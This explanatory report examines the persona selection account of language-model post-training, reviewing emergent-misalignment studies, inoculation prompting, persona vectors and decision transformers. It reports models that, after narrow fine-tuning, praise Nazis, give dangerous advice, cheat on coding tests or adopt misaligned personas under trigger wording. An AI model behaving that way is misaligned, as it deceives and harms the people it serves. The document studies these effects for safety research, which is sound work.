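# Whether goal-conditioned and population-trained agents offer an analogue of persona selection

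## Background on reinforcement learning and persona selection

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers that score the results, and changes to earn higher scores. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start instead by learning to predict human writing. Their developers then train them to behave as assistants. In February 2026, Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, which makes Claude, set out an account of this later training called the "persona selection model". In their account, a language model learns many characters from human writing, and the assistant training mostly selects one of them and refines it. It is harder to say whether agents never trained on human writing have anything comparable.

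### Learning from reward and learning from records

Picture a small robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts on square 3. Square 5 has a charger worth 10 points, square 1 has an old battery pack worth 2, and a run ends when the robot reaches either. Every move costs 1 point. The square the robot stands on is the state, a move left or right is an action, and the points that follow a move are the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode: two moves to the right earn −1 and then 9, a return of 8, while two moves to the left earn −1 and then 1, a return of 0. (Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight.)

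A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For this robot a table with three rows would do. In larger problems the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, its weights, start out random. Say the robot begins by going left or right with equal probability. It dithers, and its average return is 2. A simple learning method runs many episodes, compares each return with the average, and changes the weights in proportion to

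$$(G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave to action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the return that followed, $b$ is the average, and $\nabla$ marks the direction in which the weights must move to make the action likelier. Actions that preceded a good return become more probable and the others less so. After enough episodes the robot goes right nearly every time.

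Now suppose that two people have driven the robot by remote control for a month, on equal shifts. One always went to the charger and the other always to the battery pack. A network trained to predict the next recorded move, rather than to maximise points, copies the behaviour policy, which is the policy or mix of policies that produced the data. On square 3 it should give each direction a probability of one half, because the drivers went each way equally often. On square 4 it should predict "right" with near certainty, since only the first driver ever went there. A single move therefore determines which driver the rest of the episode will resemble. The network keeps both habits, including the one that reward training removed, and if the log also records who was on shift, it can drive in either style on request.

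### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The result is called a base model. Good prediction requires more than grammar. Suppose a man in a story wants a job, and a former colleague asks him for a reference for the same job. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what the man wants and what he might do about it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah use the word "persona" for a character that a language model has learned to simulate, including its traits, beliefs and goals. These characters may be real people, fictional people or machines.

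A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's part. Post-training then adjusts the weights to make those continuations more useful and less harmful. Commonly, supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction training on example dialogues, preference training pushes the model towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a grader or an automatic check accepts. A modern assistant has therefore learned in both of the ways the robot did, starting with prediction.

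### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah put their account in the language of probability. Pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training episode, an input $x$ with an output $y$, then acts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would answer otherwise lose weight. Written as Bayes' rule, one episode changes the distribution as follows:

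$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{persona}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{persona})$$

On the persona selection view, the posterior after training is still a distribution over personas, and the text of a particular conversation conditions it further. One can then predict what an assistant will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model assigns 98% probability to a competent, well-meaning Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The well-meaning Assistant writes code with a security hole, unasked, 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. One example of such code makes the two hypotheses roughly equally likely, and a second raises the malicious one to 98%. The code is also evidence of the malicious character's other habits, because one behaviour tends to go with others,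 which is called trait correlation. Real networks do not carry out this calculation, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah think the strict view that all fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictor is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

They also list several things that the model does not claim:

- It does not claim to be exhaustive. Understanding the Assistant may leave some of an AI assistant's behaviour unexplained, and they treat the size of that remainder as an open question.
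- Post-training can teach new capabilities. No character in the pretraining text knows the format in which Claude calls software tools.
- The Assistant need not be one coherent persona that stays the same across contexts. A prompt full of examples in which it complies with harmful requests can shift it towards complying with the next.
- Models sometimes drop out of character altogether, for instance when a user asks for the same word over and over and the output decays into something like raw pretraining text.
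- The simulation can be poor. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may be playing a competent character badly.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less persona-like, and that the scale of post-training already grew substantially in 2025. There is a little direct evidence on exhaustiveness. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B's internal activity that predicts which of two tasks the Assistant will choose. The same direction steered the choices of six other prompted personas. They found no clear sign of the fixed set of preferences one might expect beneath all the personas if a single hidden agent were playing every part.

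### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the account is a 2025 result from Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability that the user had not asked for and the answer did not disclose. In one example, reprinted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a user asks for a profile form with fields for a bio, a location and a website. Such requests have nothing to do with ethics or politics, yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model unrelated questions, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. It is the standard example of a broad shift, a change in many untrained behaviours caused by training on a narrow one.

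How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on the 48 they had fixed in advance. Later work has repeated the experiment with better controls. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the insecure code and, separately, on a matched set of secure code. They then asked each model the eight questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

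| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The insecure code causes the whole drop in the two OpenAI models, but in the two Chinese open-weight models from Qwen, some of the drop comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

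The persona account offers an explanation for why training a model on bad code could also give it bad politics. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the training raises the weight of those characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then identified the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. In pretraining documents, the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down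 suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

The same shift occurred when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on what it called a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than a worked example. That it was enough suggests to Wang and colleagues that the network already had a representation of general misalignment. Reversing the effect also took little data. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 samples of secure code reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%.

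Other results fit the persona account less well. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training on 12 open models with two random seeds each, and only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. The misalignment also appeared late. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant loss of alignment up to step 8 of 40, by which time it had seen about a thousand examples and had learned at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The persona account explains the direction of the change but does little to explain its timing, because if each example were new evidence about the Assistant's character, one would expect that character to change along with its coding.

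Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play characters as well as changing which character it plays. This is another difficulty for the idea of selection, which suggests that the characters survive while the choice among them changes. They had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, compared with 48% after secure code. The models also contradicted themselves more when asked the same question again in the same role. Even so, the model's state before fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment between questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning.

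### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. These models did not become broadly misaligned. In terms of the invented numbers above, a well-meaning Assistant and a malicious one both supply insecure code when asked, so the example is no evidence of which one is answering. Anthropic's summary compares the difference to that between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

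Two groups turned this into a general method in October 2025 and gave it the same name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but most of the broad misalignment was gone. A sentence describing the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention the errors had no effect. Training on a data set of odd but harmless tastes in art and music also produces some misalignment, and the method reduced that too.

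In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether requesting an unwanted behaviour during training protects a model against learning it. They used four settings, including one with code that passes the visible test but fails all others. Requests that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training generally protected better against learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. We would expect this if training changes a model only to the extent that the data differ from what it already predicts. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which does not require personas. Whether the evidence can distinguish this explanation from one based on personas is a separate question.

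The misalignment does not always disappear, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models trained on requests with a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in wording like that of the training requests. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The effect resembles a posterior over personas that the prompt conditions further, and Dubiński and colleagues themselves suggest that models learn "conditional personas". They also used an inoculation prompt to stop GPT-4.1 from taking on the persona of Adolf Hitler, but in some of the resulting models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back. This result fits that reading less well, because the models were responding to the prompt's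 wording more than to its meaning.

### Persona vectors

If post-training selects from what pretraining supplied, traces of the personas should exist before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from the whole of its training. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that goes with a trait. To find one, they had each snapshot continue passages about a man named Alex. In half of the passages the description made Alex evil, say, and in the other half kind. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The vector is the difference between the average activity in the two groups:

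$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Researchers can test whether the direction $v$ affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the network's activations while it generates text, a technique called steering.

They did this at 17 points in training for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and may have existed earlier, since the method only works on a network that can already write coherent sentences. Evil reached full strength within about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the assistant after all three stages of post-training. Preference training accounted for most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy, but it left the directions in place.

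This is the most direct support so far for the claim that post-training draws on something that existed before it, but the evidence has limits. The early vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The effects are also modest. At the end of pretraining, steering towards evil raised the average score by 11 points out of 100, from a base of 1.5. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most of the pattern held, but evil vectors from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also note that they measured single traits. A persona is a bundle of traits that belong together, and nobody has yet traced a whole persona through pretraining in the same way.

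All of this evidence comes from networks trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people who sabotage code also tend to mean harm. A from-scratch agent starts from random weights and learns by reinforcement learning without human text, so it has not been exposed to descriptions of such people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not count the agency of such systems as persona-based. A from-scratch agent may still have learned more than one way to behave. The corridor robot lost its second habit when trained on reward and kept it when trained on prediction, and real agents often train on many goals, against many opponents or on recordings of many drivers. The question is therefore whether an agent without human text has different behaviours to select from, and whether selecting one also brings out others.

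## What an analogue in other agents would need

Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote their account for language models and did not propose a test for other kinds of agent. The five conditions below are this report's interpretation of what the account requires. In them, a "mode" is a distinct pattern of behaviour that one network can produce and that some signal can trigger, and a "repertoire" is the set of available modes.

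1. Repertoire: one set of weights contains several modes.
2. Conditioning signal: an input, such as a prompt, a goal or a requested return, selects among them.
3. Coherence: each mode keeps its character across situations, including some that played no part in its training.
4. Trait correlation: some behaviours go with others, so that seeing one is evidence of the rest.
5. Reweighting: a little fine-tuning moves weight among modes that already exist and does not build new ones.

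Write $z$ for the signal. When nobody supplies one, the agent's behaviour is a mixture of its modes:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z)\,\pi(a \mid s, z)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent is in mode $z$, and $P(z)$ is the weight of that mode. Reweighting means fine-tuning changes $P(z)$ and leaves each $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ roughly as it was. If $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ changes a lot, training has altered a mode or built a new one.

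### How well language models meet the conditions

Language models are the standard for the comparison, so it matters how strictly they meet the last three conditions themselves.

A coherent persona can behave differently in different situations. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the characteristics of one speaker that persist across documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly treats personas as stable regions in a space whose axes are persona vectors, so a small disturbance should leave the network in the same character. This helps to distinguish a mode from a setting, because a setting that shifts behaviour smoothly from one extreme to the other has no such regions.

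*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning. The evidence so far is mixed. In Costa and Vicente's role-play questionnaire, GPT-4o answered each question several times in the same role, on a scale from 0 to 5. Its answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 2 after fine-tuning on secure code and 0 before any fine-tuning.

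The evidence for trait correlation is better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that had learned an invented word as a cue for unsafe behaviour. On a multiple-choice personality test the model normally scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. With the invented word in its system prompt, all three rose to near the top of the scale, conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, and openness barely changed. Internal measurements point the same way. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vector for "calm" has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the one for "dependable" and −0.71 with the one for "careless". The paper attributes such figures to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text. (Similarity between two vectors is not the same thing as how often two behaviours occur together, though one would expect them to be related.)

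Reweighting is the hardest condition to check, because a new mode and a newly favoured old one can produce identical behaviour. Anthropic's summary describes post-training's refinements as only roughly within the space of existing personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations of why training on a narrow task changes other behaviour. On the inference account, which resembles the persona account, the network revises an estimate of the author that it uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, training pushes the weights in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour. Only the inference account requires the behaviours to be linked before fine-tuning.

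To look for that link, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activity came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf took the four main directions of that difference in each of four unrelated domains, one of them code. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Removing these directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

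This is good evidence that something usable existed before the fine-tuning, but it has two weaknesses. Removing the directions stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as blocking its spread. The model had also been through post-training, so it is unclear where the directions came from.

Costa and Vicente's results suggest that reweighting is at most part of what happens. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 role descriptions and counted the independent directions along which its internal activity varied. There were fewer after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code or before any fine-tuning, and the difference was clearest in the final layers. They detected no loss of general knowledge. In the formula's terms, both $P(z)$ and $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ had changed, and the roles had become less distinct. An agent trained without human text should therefore not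 have to meet the reweighting condition more exactly than a language model does.

### A thermostat, a switch and a base model

Three cases show what the conditions admit and exclude.

| Condition | Thermostat | Chess program and floor sweeper on a switch | Base language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | Doubtful | Yes, two modes | Yes |
| Conditioning signal | Yes, the dial | Yes, the switch | Yes, the preceding text |
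| Coherence | Yes, trivially | Yes, each in its own domain | Partly |
| Trait correlation | No | No | Yes |
| Reweighting | No | No | Roughly |

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its set point. At 20 degrees it heats if set to 22 and stays off if set to 18, which is more naturally described as one rule with a movable threshold than as many modes. Its behaviour is coherent, since anyone who sees the heating on at 20 degrees can predict that it would also be on at 15. But that prediction concerns the same behaviour at another temperature. The thermostat does only one thing, so it has no second trait to go with the first, and it does not learn.

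Suppose a switch joins a chess program and a floor-sweeping program stored in one file. This system has two modes, each coherent in its own domain, and a signal that selects between them. But training the chess program to make a bad move changes only that program's weights, so the system sweeps floors as well as before.

Suppose instead that both programs sweep floors, but one is slow and stops for people, while the other is fast and does not stop. Suppose also that training can change the switch more easily than either program. If someone trains the robot on a few examples of fast sweeping in an empty room, the easiest way to fit them is to flip the switch, so the robot also no longer stops for people. This robot meets all five conditions, although it has only two modes and nothing in it resembles a human character. The designer built in the trait correlation. For agents that learn their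 own behaviour, the question is whether anything in their training would create such a correlation.

A base language model is a hard case because it has no separate input for the signal. Opening a letter with "Dear Sir", for example, sets up a situation and also gives evidence about the writer. The reweighting condition concerns the effect of later training, so examining the base model alone cannot show whether it is met. Wang and colleagues found that narrow training also causes broad misalignment in models without safety training, so the effect cannot be explained simply by the loss of safety training.

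Minder and colleagues tested selection more directly by putting a known persona into the pretraining data. They added short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of values and preceded by a special marker, to about 10% of the documents. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training, which used the same marker for the assistant. Models that saw the reflections from the start followed the values better than models that saw them only near the end of pretraining. The first group also chose fewer risky options in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, with a difference of about 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger one. Much of the benefit disappeared when the post-training examples did not match the persona, so a mode can be in the weights without being the one that fine-tuning selects.

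### One skipped safety check

The role of trait correlation is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose an agent operates a machine and should run a safety check before each start. It has a careful mode, a hasty mode and a hostile mode. Someone fine-tunes it on one example in which the operator skips the check. That example counts as evidence, as in the Bayesian version of the persona account.

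| Mode | Prior weight | Chance of skipping the check | Weight after one example | Chance of unrelated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| Hasty | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Multiplying each prior by the chance of skipping the check gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.010, which add up to 0.043. Dividing each product by that total gives the new weights. Haste is a more likely explanation than hostility, because the hasty mode started with four times the weight of the hostile one and skips the check 60% as often.

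The last column concerns something the example never mentioned, such as damaging another machine. Before the example, the expected chance of such harm is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.08 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.0137$$

or 1.4%. With the new weights it is 14.5%. The hostile mode accounts for 96% of that figure even though it has less than a quarter of the weight. A second example of a skipped check would raise the chance of harm to 25%.

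The traits are no longer correlated if the three modes keep their priors and their chances of skipping the check, but all do unrelated harm at the same average rate of 1.37%. One example still shifts the weights to 0.21, 0.56 and 0.23, so the agent becomes much more likely to skip the check again. Its expected chance of harm stays at 1.37%, because every mode has the same rate.

The general rule fits in one line. Let $o$ be a mode's chance of skipping the check and $h$ its chance of unrelated harm, and take averages over the prior weights. Then

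$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{skipped}] = \mathbb{E}[h] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(o, h)}{\mathbb{E}[o]}$$

The covariance is positive when the modes that tend to skip the check also tend to do harm. In the example it is 0.00566, and dividing it by 0.043 gives the increase of 13.2 percentage points. If the covariance is zero, training causes no broad shift, no matter how many modes the agent has or how far their weights move. If it is negative, training on skipped checks makes the agent less harmful.

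The broad shift therefore comes from correlations between traits, not just from having many modes. A robot might have a hundred ways of walking and a signal that selects among them. Training it to limp would change only how it walks, unless some of those gaits also came with another trait, such as a tendency to run into people.

### The objection that the evidence fits either way

In the comments on Anthropic's post about the persona selection model, one reader objected that most of its evidence from generalisation could have supported the account whichever way the results came out. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and never learned to write it securely. If emergent misalignment did not exist, the persona account would have "predicted" that a model trained on such code stays well-meaning too. The reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance, since known results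 are easy to explain.

Marks replied that the training examples do not look like honest mistakes. Marks estimated that in about a sixth of them, the answer adds an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. Another example passes customers' insurance data to a function whose manual warns in a red box against using it on untrusted input. Such behaviour is more typical of malice or sarcasm than of good intentions. Marks would not have taken the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the account, but thought that nobody could reasonably have taken it as evidence in favour. Marks also pointed to a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to see how the opposite result could have supported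 the account, and the reader admitted that this example was harder to explain away.

The reader then argued that if careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, insecure code is only weak evidence of malice, so a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time after the training would fit the persona account well. Marks answered that the relevant comparison is with the same model before the training, which already accounts for how common malice was to begin with. Marks's wording assumed that malice is the more likely explanation of insecure code, which the reader had denied, but the argument needs only that malicious people are more likely than others to write such code.

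Marks is right about the direction of the change, because the covariance can be positive without being large, but the reader has a point about its size. If the hostile mode's prior in the worked example is cut from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the difference is given to the hasty mode, one skipped check raises the expected chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.9%. Costa and Vicente collected 240 answers from each model, and at that rate about two of them would be harmful. A researcher could easily mistake so small an effect for no effect. Nobody had written down the prior for a malicious Assistant before 2025, so the account could have fit anything from a barely visible effect to a dramatic one.

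The persona account predicts more misaligned answers after training on insecure code than after training on the same code presented as teaching material, but one of Nadaf's experiments found the opposite. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. Nadaf thinks the judged scores are too coarse at this scale and relies on a finer measure, how far the first step of training raises the probability of prepared misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code scores about 7% higher on that measure. The choice may well be right, but a prediction fixed in advance would remove the freedom to switch measures.

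### What a forward prediction would look like

Before fine-tuning the agent in the worked example, researchers would measure how often each mode skips the check and how often it does unrelated harm, estimate the weights, and publish a forward prediction of 14.5%. They would also state which results would count against it, such as a rate that stays near 1.4%. They would then fine-tune the agent and measure the actual rate. Ideally, a rival account would predict a different result.

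Several studies from 2026 provide part of what an analogue would need. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model has a default persona that influences all its other roles, so a habit learned in a role close to the default should spread widely. They trained 120 models on four habits, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, each under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured the distance between the network's internal activity under that prompt and its activity under the default. The greater the distance, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt used in training, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

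They also deliberately reduced the distance, from 0.022 to 0.001, by training the model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default. When the model then learned to cheat under the playful prompt, it cheated just as often under other prompts. Before this change, the gap had been 18.5 percentage points. In another comparison, training the model to respond under one unusual prompt as it would under another barely changed the distance to the default, but the gap for flattery still fell from 26 points to 17, so some of the effect may come from the extra training itself.

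Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, make more exact forecasts with less theory. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate elsewhere, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

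where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out rates close to 0 or 1. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the rates of the fifth, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice (1 would be perfect). This is real prediction, but it does little to support personas in particular, because any account on which behaviours are linked allows for such a line. Training only the last three layers also made unsafe advice spread less for the same rate in the training domain, and nothing in the persona account says where in the network one should train.

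Nadaf comes closest to testing the theories against each other. If a fixed number of bad examples covers four subjects instead of one, the misalignment should increase on the inference account, because faults in four subjects are stronger evidence about an author than faults in one. The accumulation account implies that it should decrease. Nadaf found that it increased. But the strongest form of the inference account also implies that the network can move along the persona directions with almost no loss of performance on its original training objective. Nadaf looked for such flat directions and found none, so that form of the account failed.

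The worked example requires listing the modes and measuring each one separately. None of these studies could do that, because nobody has a list of a language model's personas. An agent that takes a requested return or a goal as an explicit input is easier to study this way, because researchers can set the input to each value in turn and count what the agent does.

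## Decision transformers and conditioning on return

A score is the simplest explicit signal to give an agent. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. *Decision Transformer* (2021), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, introduced a model that learns to predict the actions in such recordings, much as a language model learns to predict text. The user then specifies a return, and the model produces actions like those that accompanied that return in the data.

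### Returns, states and actions as tokens

Each recorded episode becomes a sequence that lists the return-to-go, the state and the action at each step. The return-to-go $\hat R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, which is easy to compute because the episode is already over.

For the corridor robot, a trip to the charger is written as (8, square 3, right, 9, square 4, right), and a trip to the battery pack as (0, square 3, left, 1, square 2, left). In each trip, the remaining return rises by 1 after the first move because it no longer includes the 1-point penalty for that move.

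A separate linear layer turns each kind of entry into a token, here a vector of fixed length, and a second vector marks the time step. The tokens of the last $K$ steps, $3K$ in all, go into a transformer of the GPT type, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. At each state token, the network predicts the action that followed. For discrete actions, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{<t})$$

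For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the decision transformer minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Neither this loss nor the one for discrete actions favours high returns, so the network learns from poor episodes as much as from good ones and learns to associate each with its return.

When the agent acts, nobody knows the future return, so the user supplies a target in its place:

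1. The user chooses a target return and enters it with the starting state.
2. The network predicts an action, and the agent carries it out.
3. The environment supplies a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new target and state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

With a target of 8 on square 3, the robot goes right, loses 1 point and continues with a target of 9. With a target of 0, it goes left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes subtracting each reward from the target as closed-loop control, because at every step the network conditions on what has happened so far rather than following a plan made at the start.

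### The policy that the network approximates

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a network would learn from this loss with unlimited data. Write $\mu(a \mid s)$ for the behaviour policy and $g$ for the requested return. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(g \mid s)}$$

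For a decision transformer, $s$ stands for the whole recent history. The fraction is how often the return $g$ followed action $a$ in state $s$, divided by how often it followed from that state overall. An action that makes $g$ twice as likely as usual becomes twice as probable, and an action that never led to $g$ gets probability zero. On square 3, the two drivers of the corridor robot went each way half the time. A return of 8 always followed "right" and never followed "left", so requesting a return of 8 multiplies the probability of "right" by 1/0.5, raising it from 0.5 to 1.

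The same rule applies to whole drivers. If the recordings come from several drivers $d$, the request changes the weight of each one:

$$P(d \mid s, g) \propto P(d \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, d)$$

Conditioning on return has the same form as the update in the persona account, with the requested return replacing the training example. But the request doesn't change the network's weights, so it works more like a prompt than like fine-tuning.

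Chen and colleagues have a little evidence that the network keeps track of which policy is acting. When they cut the history to a single step, the score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9, and on Pong from 106.1 to 2.5, where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that the history helps the network identify the policy, but they did not test this directly, and the history could also help in other ways.

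### The results of 2021

Conditioning on return predates the decision transformer. In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, in which a network takes the desired reward as an input and outputs actions, whereas earlier methods took actions as inputs and predicted rewards. According to Chen and colleagues, the practical upside-down methods differ from the decision transformer mainly in architecture and in the length of the history.

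"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" mainly compares the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that estimates the value of each action and is designed to keep the estimates low. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and conservative Q-learning 63.9, where 100 is an expert policy. Both methods were also trained on four Atari games, using 1% of the steps that another agent had recorded while learning. The decision transformer was competitive on three games but far behind on Qbert, where it scored 15.4 against 104.2.

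Three of the robot data sets are similar to the corridor with two drivers. In each, half of the steps come from an expert policy and half from a mediocre one whose return is about a third as high. A network that copied the mixture without a requested return scored 59.9, 79.6 and 36.6 on the three robots. The decision transformer scored 86.8, 107.6 and 108.1, with an expert-level return requested on two of the robots and about half that level on the third. This is good evidence that a requested return can select one of two behaviours that a network has learned together.

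Chen and colleagues also tested whether the method does more than imitate the best episodes. They compared it with cloning, which is imitation without a requested return, using either all of the data or only the best 10%, 25% or 40%.

| Data | Decision transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Walker robot | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
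| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

The robot rows use recordings from an agent's whole training run, up to a mediocre level. Where data are plentiful, cloning the best episodes works about as well as the decision transformer, and cloning the best 10% scored slightly higher overall on the robot tasks in this comparison. With the small Atari data sets, discarding episodes hurts performance, and the decision transformer does much better. It seems to learn something from bad episodes that helps it imitate good ones.

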